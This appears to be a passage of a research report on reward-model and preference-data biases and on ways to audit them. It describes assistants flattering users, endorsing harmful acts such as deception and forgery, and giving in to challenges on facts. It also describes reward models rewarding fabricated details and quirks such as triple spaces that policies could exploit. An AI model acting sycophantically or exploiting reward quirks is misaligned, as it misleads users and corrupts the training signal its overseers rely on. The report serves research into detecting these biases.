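All of these findings concern reward models. Finished assistants also go through other training, and their political answers change with the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compared six assistants' answers to survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. When the assistants had no information about who was asking, they were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. Claiming to be a university researcher had no comparable effect. An assistant's apparent leaning may therefore be partly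 sycophancy towards the person it takes the questioner to be, so it is a poor guide to the leaning of its reward model.

### What flattery does to users

The best evidence on the harm from sycophancy also comes from finished assistants. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 assistants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and measured how often they explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

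On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the assistants' rate was 48% higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, the assistants sided with the author 51% of the time. They endorsed harmful actions, such as deception and forgery, 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that assistants affirm users 49% more often than people do, matches the mean of 48, 51 and 47, so it is probably a difference in percentage points.

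The rates count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical assistant gave such an answer to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions, so the rates don't mean that assistants approve of half the misconduct users describe to them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, such as one adapted from a Reddit post, and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant set up to either side with them or disagree.

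In the live conversations, people whose assistant took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Telling people the reply came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on their judgement.

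The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured what people said they intended to do after a single conversation, and actual behaviour may differ.

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher and were more willing to come back with similar questions. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants did not seem to notice the sycophancy, perhaps because the assistants rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the assistant replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

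The preference for sycophancy also appears over a longer period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic assistant were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

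## Where do the biases come from?

Biases in reward models can come from four sources. Raters are one likely source, because people like assistants that take their side. Dataset builders are another, because they decide who rates and which answers the raters see. A third is the language models that write most of the answers and sometimes label them as well. The fourth is the reward model, which adds tendencies of its own, some from the way it learns and some from the language model it started as. The evidence for these sources varies widely in quality. Researchers have changed the models that write the answers and seen the bias change with them, but the evidence about raters is mostly indirect.

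### Raters who rely on easy cues

A rater can see at a glance which answer is longer, but has to read both to find a mistake. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how much raters read by showing 300 people 1,000 pairs of answers, three people to a pair, with all the text blurred except where the mouse pointed. On average, participants uncovered 55% of the words in the answers. Some of the rest were words like "a" and "the", which readers skip anyway, but the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, especially the answers participants rejected. Many participants seem to have decided partway through. They would often miss an error in the last paragraph, but could still see the answer's length through the blur.

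Raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had read 57%, which de Langis and colleagues take to mean that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the labels. But raters who all skip the ends of answers will miss the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are sound. Reading through a moving window is also slower than ordinary reading, so people may skim differently in normal work.

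Raters probably rely more on easy cues when they are rushed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons raters fall back on superficial features, and adds that they judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever stands out. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) found that label quality fell over long sessions, though less under the labelling scheme it proposes. Only five annotators used each scheme, so this is weak evidence about tiredness. Annotators who simply chose between two answers spent about 45 seconds on each example, enough to read 180 words at 240 words a minute. That is roughly half the average length of a prompt and two answers in the mouse-tracking study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts.

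Easy cues can influence judgements most when two answers are close in quality. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements after three days, they were least consistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers kept only the clear preferences for their tests. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects votes on chatbot answers, lists length, confidence, emojis and a conversational tone as likely to sway voters, but does not measure their effect.

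There is even less evidence about expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether people favor vague answers to questions about language-processing research. They rated the answers themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They agreed with each other 86% of the time, compared with 72 to 81% for the crowd workers who judged other features. Their higher agreement may be due to their expertise or to knowing what the test was for.

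### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters' working conditions could bias their preferences. Companies often hire raters through contractors, who may also have them label violent or abusive material. If this work leaves raters distressed for long periods, they might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, agree without reservation and put off advice. Raters at the same contractor have similar workloads, so their preferences could shift together.

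Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A tilt of that size could explain the spread of lists under a weak KL penalty.

These 3 points remain regardless of how many raters there are or whether their moods are linked. Linked moods cause a separate problem by making the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. All of these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare answers for RLHF.

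The hypothesis is still only a proposal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analysed no preference data, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but only companies hold the records needed to test it. Outsiders could test whether finished models turn to this comforting style on prompts about crisis or loss but not on neutral questions. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because deliberately training a model to comfort people in distress would produce the same pattern.

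### Which answers and which raters get into the data

Even careful raters can produce misleading data if the sample of answers or people is lopsided. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) examined two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 people in 38 countries, and 21 different language models wrote the answers. The part of the Community Alignment dataset they used has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the answers.

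The researchers wanted to separate the general rules that reward models learn from what they memorise. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different selections of users, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not of the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that the 20 models assign to the rater's choice, minus the average probability that the other five assign to it.

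Two raters might disagree about the pencil answers from the start of this report. If one picks the padded answer, the 20 models trained on this label might give the pick a probability of 0.95, and the five that weren't might give it 0.85. Memorisation is then only 0.10, because the models had already learned from other pairs that longer answers win. If the other rater picks the short answer, the 20 models trained on that label might give the pick 0.80 and the other five 0.35, so memorisation is 0.45. A reward model gets this second label right only by memorising it as an exception to the rule.

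To find out which pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 features, including its length, politeness, emotional tone and whether it did what the user asked. They added information from the datasets, such as users' education, and trained a small network to predict each pair's results from the differences between its two answers. For pairs the reward models had not seen, the network explained 52% of the variation in PRISM and 38% in the Community data.

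In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written the answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have recognised their styles. They favoured largely the same language models as the users did, with rank correlations above 0.8, and did badly on unseen pairs in which a user preferred an answer from a less popular one. An answer's score thus depends partly on how good the answers from its language model usually are. This is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but it underrates good answers from weak models, and a policy can exploit it by copying the popular style.

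Averaging did not remove this preference. The result for each unseen pair was an average over five reward models, each trained on a different selection of users, and the writer's identity still predicted where that average was wrong.

The Community data contain no such cue, because the same writer produced all the answers. The strongest predictor of memorisation in these data was how clearly users preferred one answer, followed by information about the users. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, and had to memorise those people's choices. Nearly all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to reach the less educated. Verhoeven and colleagues found no clear difference between these people and other users in their English or the topics they discussed, and conclude that the reward models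 had memorised a trait of the group recruited in that wave.

It isn't clear what the trait is. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in these data, so the analysis can't distinguish a quirk of the second wave from a real difference in what less educated people want. If the difference is real, the problem is less the sample than a reward model that learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everyone.

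The general rules that the reward models learned were crude. The models predicted the winning answer in unseen pairs well when it was longer, more complex or more compliant, and memorised the cases where it wasn't. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation often had very short winning answers, sometimes a single word. The models did not learn sycophancy as a general rule. The features that measured it mattered little overall, and the models did notably worse on unseen pairs in which only the winning answer accepted the user's framing without question.

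These are associations, and the researchers did not test them by changing the data. The reward models had only 1 billion parameters and predicted just 63% and 69% of picks correctly on the two datasets. To see memorisation clearly, Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although one pass gave the best accuracy. A well-tuned reward model would probably memorise less. The researchers got much the same results when they repeated a reduced version of the work with a 3-billion-parameter model.

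### Models that write the answers

A language model can pass on a bias through the answers it writes even when no single answer shows the bias. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case in the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. It did so 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

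Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, 125,000 pairs, had no rater. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer in these pairs, and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The developers assumed that the stronger model's answers were better, but the stronger model also gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the weaker one.

Suppose one answer in a pair gives in and the other doesn't. If the models that wrote them both rarely give in, the odds are about 22.5 to 1 that the answer that gives in came from the stronger model and is therefore labelled "preferred". A reward that fits these labels would score giving in ln(22.5), or about 3.1 points, higher. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in should therefore predict the trained model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers,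 and this log ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

The model trained on the original labels gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the weak model's answers counted as preferred. The prompts and answers were identical, so the labels alone made the difference.

The data contain almost no answers that give in to the user. Only 4% of the conversations have several turns, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them with a sycophantic reply. Agreement with the user's stance was about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, at 5.9% and 6.4%. When only one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The labels therefore penalized open agreement with falsehoods, yet the trained model still became more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues'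 account, in which raters reward agreement and training magnifies it, doesn't fit this case.

The signal for sycophancy seems to be spread thinly over the dataset. Blank and colleagues used a method that finds the training pairs most responsible for a behaviour, and removed up to 60,000 of them without reducing sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs found by the same method had reduced a different bad behaviour by 63%. Presumably the stronger model's answers share some quality of style or content that tends to accompany giving in to the user, and the trained model learns both. The experiments don't identify that quality.

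For the other large part of the dataset, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from the answers of 23 models. Training on that part alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much. Blank and colleagues suggest that stronger models write better answers and also give in to users more often, so a judge that picks the better answers tends to pick those from more sycophantic models. Using answers from many models weakens the effect.

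The experiments used DPO and six related methods, without a separate reward model. Reward models train on the same kind of labels with a similar loss, so they would probably learn the bias too, but that is untested. The trained models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the only behaviour measured was giving in on multiple-choice questions.

### What the reward model adds

Bharadwaj and colleagues directly compared reward models with people. They had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Any rewriting also changes small things besides the intended feature, so they rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then scored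 the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The extra length added nothing in these pairs, though people do often favour longer answers. The reward models also favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. On vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. On structure, they disagreed with people in only 12.6% of pairs, because people liked the structured answers too. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, while general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it in 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

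On average across the five features, people slightly favored the answer with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between their choices and the difference between the two answers), while a strong reward model favored the answer with more of it (+0.36).

This result does not clear the raters who labelled the training data, because different people judged these pairs. The new raters also worked under better conditions than many raters do. Each judged at most three pairs, spent three to four minutes on each, earned the equivalent of $15 an hour and had to justify every choice in writing. People in that position have little reason to fall back on easy cues. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, whereas the new raters chose the answer with more jargon in about a fifth of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer another explanation,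 that a feature stands out more when everything else is equal. Either way, the −0.12 shows what attentive people want and does not describe the labels that the reward models learned from.

The training labels may explain some of the reward models' preferences but not others. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 training pairs and found that the labels favor structure and jargon, so a reward model could have learned those preferences from them. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, however, the labels were about as closely related to the feature as the new raters' picks were. If the labels favored long or vague answers no more than careful people do, bias in the labels cannot explain why reward models favor them.

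The length bias may arise as Moya and colleagues' theory describes, with length standing in for quality that the reward model measures imperfectly. The same could be true of vague answers that touch on many topics. Nobody has tested this on the Skywork data. The percentages are also uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, because there are only 100 pairs for each feature.

### What comes with the starting model

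Some of a reward model's preferences are in place before it sees any preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* finds that Llama-based reward models favour words about achievement while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships, and traces this difference to the language models they were built from. When the plain pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma were asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns already showed the same difference.

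The researchers also treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. For any two models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is, up to a constant for each prompt, proportional to

log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

The reward for turning Gemma into Llama, weighted to ignore words neither model would use, was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love" among more than 85,000 tokens. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

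Sycophancy may also begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Even the pretrained models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time on one test, where 50% would be neutral.

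This result seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' finding that sycophancy more than doubled in OLMo 3, one of the three families, but the two teams used very different tests. Yang and colleagues pressed the model with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited sources, and it gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training and 63.8% afterwards. In Blank and colleagues' test, the user challenged the model only once, often bluntly but without detailed evidence, and the rate rose from 12% to 32%. Preference training may mainly affect how much pressure it takes to make the model give in. On Tülu 3, the other model both teams tested, both found that preference training slightly reduced giving in.

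Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training, and therefore human preference, is less responsible for the biases. The claim about preference training is better supported than the claim about human preference. GPT models or a fixed rule supplied most of the labels for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so those results are weak evidence about human raters. Many of the example answers for fine-tuning came from larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, and human preferences could have entered that way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not trace it. They also found that, in all three families, preferred answers were on average more sycophantic than rejected ones by a measure taken from the models' activations. Preference data did push the models toward sycophancy, although there were between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as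 preference examples.

### What the members of an ensemble share

The reward models in an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same preference data, so they pick up the same rater habits, any skew from how the raters were recruited, and any biases from the models that wrote the answers. They are also trained by the same procedure, so if one uses length as a proxy for quality, the others probably do too.

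An ensemble can combine reward models built on different starting models, such as Llama and Gemma, which differ by more than the random seed that Eisenstein and colleagues varied. These models may still be more alike than they seem if the developers of both families fine-tuned on answers from the same commercial models.

Developers can also vary the data by collecting a separate dataset for each member, with different contractors and answer-writing models. The choice of writers made the difference between 35% and 0.6% in Blank and colleagues' experiment, so this variety could matter a great deal. But a habit that most people have, such as deciding before they finish reading an answer, would appear in every dataset.

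## How can preference data be audited?

A bias that most raters share survives the averaging of reward models, but it also appears in their labels, so an auditor can look for it before anyone trains on the data. This is easiest when the auditor already suspects that a particular feature sways raters.

### Testing a suspected feature

Suppose an auditor suspects that raters favour long answers. Reviewers pick out 500 pairs from the dataset whose answers they judge equal in content, and find that raters chose the longer answer in 290 of them, or 58%. If raters ignored length, this share would vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The observed share is 3.6 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance would produce about once in 3,000 such audits. A reward model that fitted these labels exactly would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.58 / 0.42),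 or 0.32 points.

Finding no clear bias in 500 pairs is less informative. Under a weak KL penalty, a 53% tilt towards lists could raise the share of a policy's answers that use them from 8% to half. In 500 pairs, that tilt is only 1.3 standard errors from an even split. The auditor would need about 3,600 pairs to detect it as clearly as a 58% tilt in 500 pairs.

The calculation also treats the 500 choices as independent, which they rarely are. Suppose ten raters made 50 choices each, and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05. The formula Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for linked raters divides the sample size by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The 500 choices are then equivalent to about 145 independent ones, and 58% is only 1.9 standard errors from 50%.

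Reviewers seldom have time to match thousands of pairs by hand, so auditors usually run a logistic regression instead:

P(rater picks A) = sigmoid(α + β · z + γ · x)

Here z is how much more of the suspected feature answer A has than answer B, and x is the difference between the answers in a control, a property the auditor wants to hold constant. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts which answer is picked after accounting for x.

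Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one answer contains a list, and that answer is the longer one in 800 pairs. Raters don't care about lists but pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The answer with the list then wins 480 of the 800 pairs where it is longer and 80 of the 200 where it is shorter. Its overall win rate is 56%, which is 3.8 standard errors above 50%. An auditor who only counted wins would report a preference for lists. Controlling for length gives a coefficient β of zero for lists and a coefficient of 0.41 for length.

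A regression can control only for what someone has measured. If longer answers are also more accurate and nobody measured accuracy, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to length. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this regression to seven preference datasets but leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. Correctness may determine the labels on those questions, and the method is unlikely to detect it. The results therefore don't show whether raters reward padding in answers like the one about the pencils.

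### Finding features that nobody suspected

Movva and colleagues also use a method to find the features to test. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few features. The network has 32 features and uses about four per pair, which pushes each feature towards one recognisable contrast, such as emojis in one answer and none in the other.

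To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs of answers in which the feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model, given only that description, marks which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues drop every feature whose description fails this check. They use the labels only after that, when they run the regression with the difference in word count as a control.

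The table gives some of the results. The change in win rate is for answers with more of the feature relative to answers with less of it, at equal length. LMArena is the newer name of Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
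| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |

The sustainability result shows why an auditor has to read the pairs as well as the coefficients. The raters don't seem hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them place themselves at the centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the answers had mentioned sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model could still learn a general penalty for mentioning sustainability and apply it even when the question is about the environment.

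Some preferences reverse between datasets. An informal tone makes an answer more likely to be preferred on LMArena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of the features compared. Developers often mix such datasets, and the opposing preferences may then cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

The first half of the method needs no labels, so developers can use it before paying raters. It shows which preferences a dataset can measure, since raters can't express a preference about a point on which the two answers always agree. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the two answers in a pair differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where a single model was instructed to write answers with diverse values, they differ mostly in content.

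Movva and colleagues' features predicted raters' picks with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore account for about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and the remaining third could include biases that the audit missed.

In the second check, a language model compared the features with some raters' written explanations of their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched a feature that was active in the pair, but 33% also matched a randomly chosen inactive one, so the matching was lenient. Finally, three outside machine-learning researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

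In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model one pair of outputs and its label at a time and ask for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar rules, keep one from each group, and have the model apply each rule to every pair. They then discard rules that disagree with the raters more often than they agree, as well as rules that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. They call the short list of remaining rules a constitution.

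"Inverse Constitutional AI" infers a constitution, or list of principles, from preference labels and tests whether a language model that follows it can reproduce labels it has not seen. In one test, the paper flipped every label in human comparisons from AlpacaEval so that the worse answer won. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels on its own and with 66% when it followed a constitution written from 65 other pairs. With the original labels, the constitution did not improve agreement because GPT-4o already agreed with the raters. The test is therefore weakest where the auditor's model already favors the same answers as the raters, which is likely for common biases such as a preference for structured answers.

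The same researchers looked for biases by generating 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picking out the suspicious ones by hand, and testing those on about 13,000 pairs. The rule favouring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched raters' choices in 57.1% of relevant pairs from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% from PRISM. For AlpacaEval it matched 52.2% of about 520 pairs, only one standard error above 50%, although the researchers describe the bias as consistent across datasets. A rule favouring numbered lists matched raters' choices in 62% to 73% of relevant pairs, but the researchers did not control for length.

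Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as the rule-based method, which missed LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

A later toolkit, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built on the rule-based method, mainly tests a ready-made list of traits. For each pair, a language model marks which answer is, say, more confident, and the toolkit compares these marks with the raters' picks. Its measure is

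strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the marks separate the two answers. Cohen's kappa, κ, measures agreement beyond chance, which here equals twice the agreement rate minus one. If one answer in every pair were more verbose and that answer won 58% of the time, as in the 500 pairs above, the strength would be 0.16.

That is also the strength of verbosity in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11 and admitting uncertainty −0.05. Correctness may score lower partly because fewer pairs differ in it. Without controls, the toolkit can't separate verbosity from formatting, which tend to occur together. Findeis and colleagues say feedback "encourages" a trait, but they mean only that the trait correlates with the choices.

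Searches can also start from the trained reward model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, sampled answers from several open models, scored them with a reward model, and asked a language model which features the high-scoring answers shared. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model gives higher scores on average to the versions with it, but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the versions without it. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them, and repeats.

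The researchers applied this search to Skywork-Llama-8B. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search began with spelling errors, which lowered the reward model's score. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the score more, and extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces between words, raised the score by 0.41, and few auditors would have thought to test it.

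On questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to answers with unsourced quotations from named officials. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, made-up details about the event, which raised the reward by 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large predicts that about 93 in 100 raters would prefer the answer with made-up details, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of pairs.

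The search ended with 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. The researchers also planted known biases in a reward model to see what the search would miss. It proposed the right feature most reliably when many of the sampled answers had it and many lacked it, so rare features are easy to overlook. The prompts were synthetic, and finding out whether a policy would learn to write triple spaces would require testing the policy's own answers.

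*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search. From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, it identified six possible routes to reward hacking, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Searches like these can reveal biases that no label audit would find, but they don't show which labels, if any, caused them.

### Changing one feature at a time

A feature that predicts the label may only be correlated with what the raters were responding to. To test whether the feature itself affects their choices, an auditor has to change it and keep everything else the same. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for reward models, and the same design works for raters.

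The obvious measure of a feature's effect, the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it, can include the effects of other features. If film reviews with a negative tone also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos and could be large even for a reward model that ignores tone.

Asking a language model to rewrite each answer with only the tone changed is better, but the model also corrects errors. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with a feature that should not affect the score, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

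Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score was still −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the right answer, zero. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimated effect is the average of

r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) for answers that start with the feature, and

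r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for answers that start without it.

As Reber and colleagues added typos to more words, the estimates from the plain comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to it. They proved that the double rewrite is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score separately from the feature. The first condition fails if, for example, a rewriter makes mistakes when it lengthens an answer but not when it shortens one.

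Fein and colleagues' length test uses a single-rewrite design, so it can't separate the effect of padding from the rewriter's side effects.

On several leading reward models of 2024, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared pairs of rewrites and still found that reward models favoured longer answers more often than people did. The double rewrite did show that OffsetBias-RM, a corrected version of FsfairX, had reduced length bias by less than the plain comparison suggested, and the correction may have started to penalise complexity.

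Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. Reber and colleagues let the user choose between the two effects. For predicting reward hacking, the effect of adding is probably more useful, since a policy gains reward by adding lists or padding to answers that didn't have them.

Auditing a reward model with this method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost about $60. Auditing raters costs more because people have to judge the new pairs. Some features are also hard to isolate. A rewriter told to make an answer "more helpful" will change its content, and a slightly different instruction will change something else, so the wording of the instruction determines what the audit measures.

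### Splitting the labels by rater, group and time

An average over all raters can hide disagreement among them. Movva and colleagues let the coefficient β vary by rater in Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice. Raters differed most on lists versus paragraphs. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

Comparing groups of raters can show how a preference depends on expertise. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of 10,000 pairs. Feedback Forensics measured the strength of the preference for verbose answers as 0.30 and 0.32 in two samples of expert labels, 0.37 in both samples of non-expert labels, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. If every pair differed in verbosity, the more verbose answer won about 65% of the time with experts and 69% with GPT-4 Turbo. Hiring experts would weaken this preference but not remove it,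 and replacing raters with GPT-4 Turbo would strengthen it.

People and language models can also have opposite preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies the length-controlled regression to both. Three language models favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. An auditor of data with both human and model labels therefore needs to know which model, if any, produced each label.

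Audits of small groups need caution because many different rules might fit a few preference pairs equally well. In PRISM, people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The rules that Inverse Constitutional AI extracted suggest that the first group liked brevity and the second wanted more detail. These rules came from 30 and 80 pairs, with none held back for testing. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation confirms a prejudice about a group.

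Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for strained raters that needs the most detailed split of the data, because it compares each rater's choices over time. For each choice, the auditor estimates the rater's recent exposure from the share of distressing prompts among the items just before it. Timestamps give the length of the session and the gaps between judgements. The auditor then checks whether the preference for comforting answers rises with exposure, and whether it shifts for many raters at once.

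The timing of the shift would depend on what causes the strain. If the preference work itself is distressing, the shift should appear within a session as difficult prompts accumulate. If raters also moderate violent material, the shift should follow those assignments, sometimes with a delay.

A change in the task could produce the same drift. Raters who see more prompts about grief may choose comforting answers more often because comfort suits those prompts. The auditor therefore has to compare choices on the same topics and account for changes in the instructions or in the models that write the answers. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, or never appears within sessions, the hypothesis loses support. If the drift remains, an experiment would still be needed to show that strain caused it.

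Public datasets rarely allow this audit because they normally contain the prompts, answers and labels, often timestamps, and only sometimes rater identifiers. An auditor also needs each rater's earlier tasks and the content they saw, their hours and breaks, the contractor, and the dates of changes to instructions and models. Without rater identifiers, an auditor can still look for sudden changes over time and differences between topics. Recruitment records also matter. Verhoeven and colleagues could trace a weakness of their reward models to one recruitment wave in Community Alignment only because the dataset's creators had recorded the waves.

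Developers who check a reward model against held-out labels won't find this kind of bias if the same strained raters produced those labels.

### Who decides what should count?

None of these methods shows that a preference is mistaken. A regression shows that a feature correlates with the label, and a good counterfactual pair shows that the feature changes which response a rater chooses, but the rater may have had a good reason to respond to that feature.

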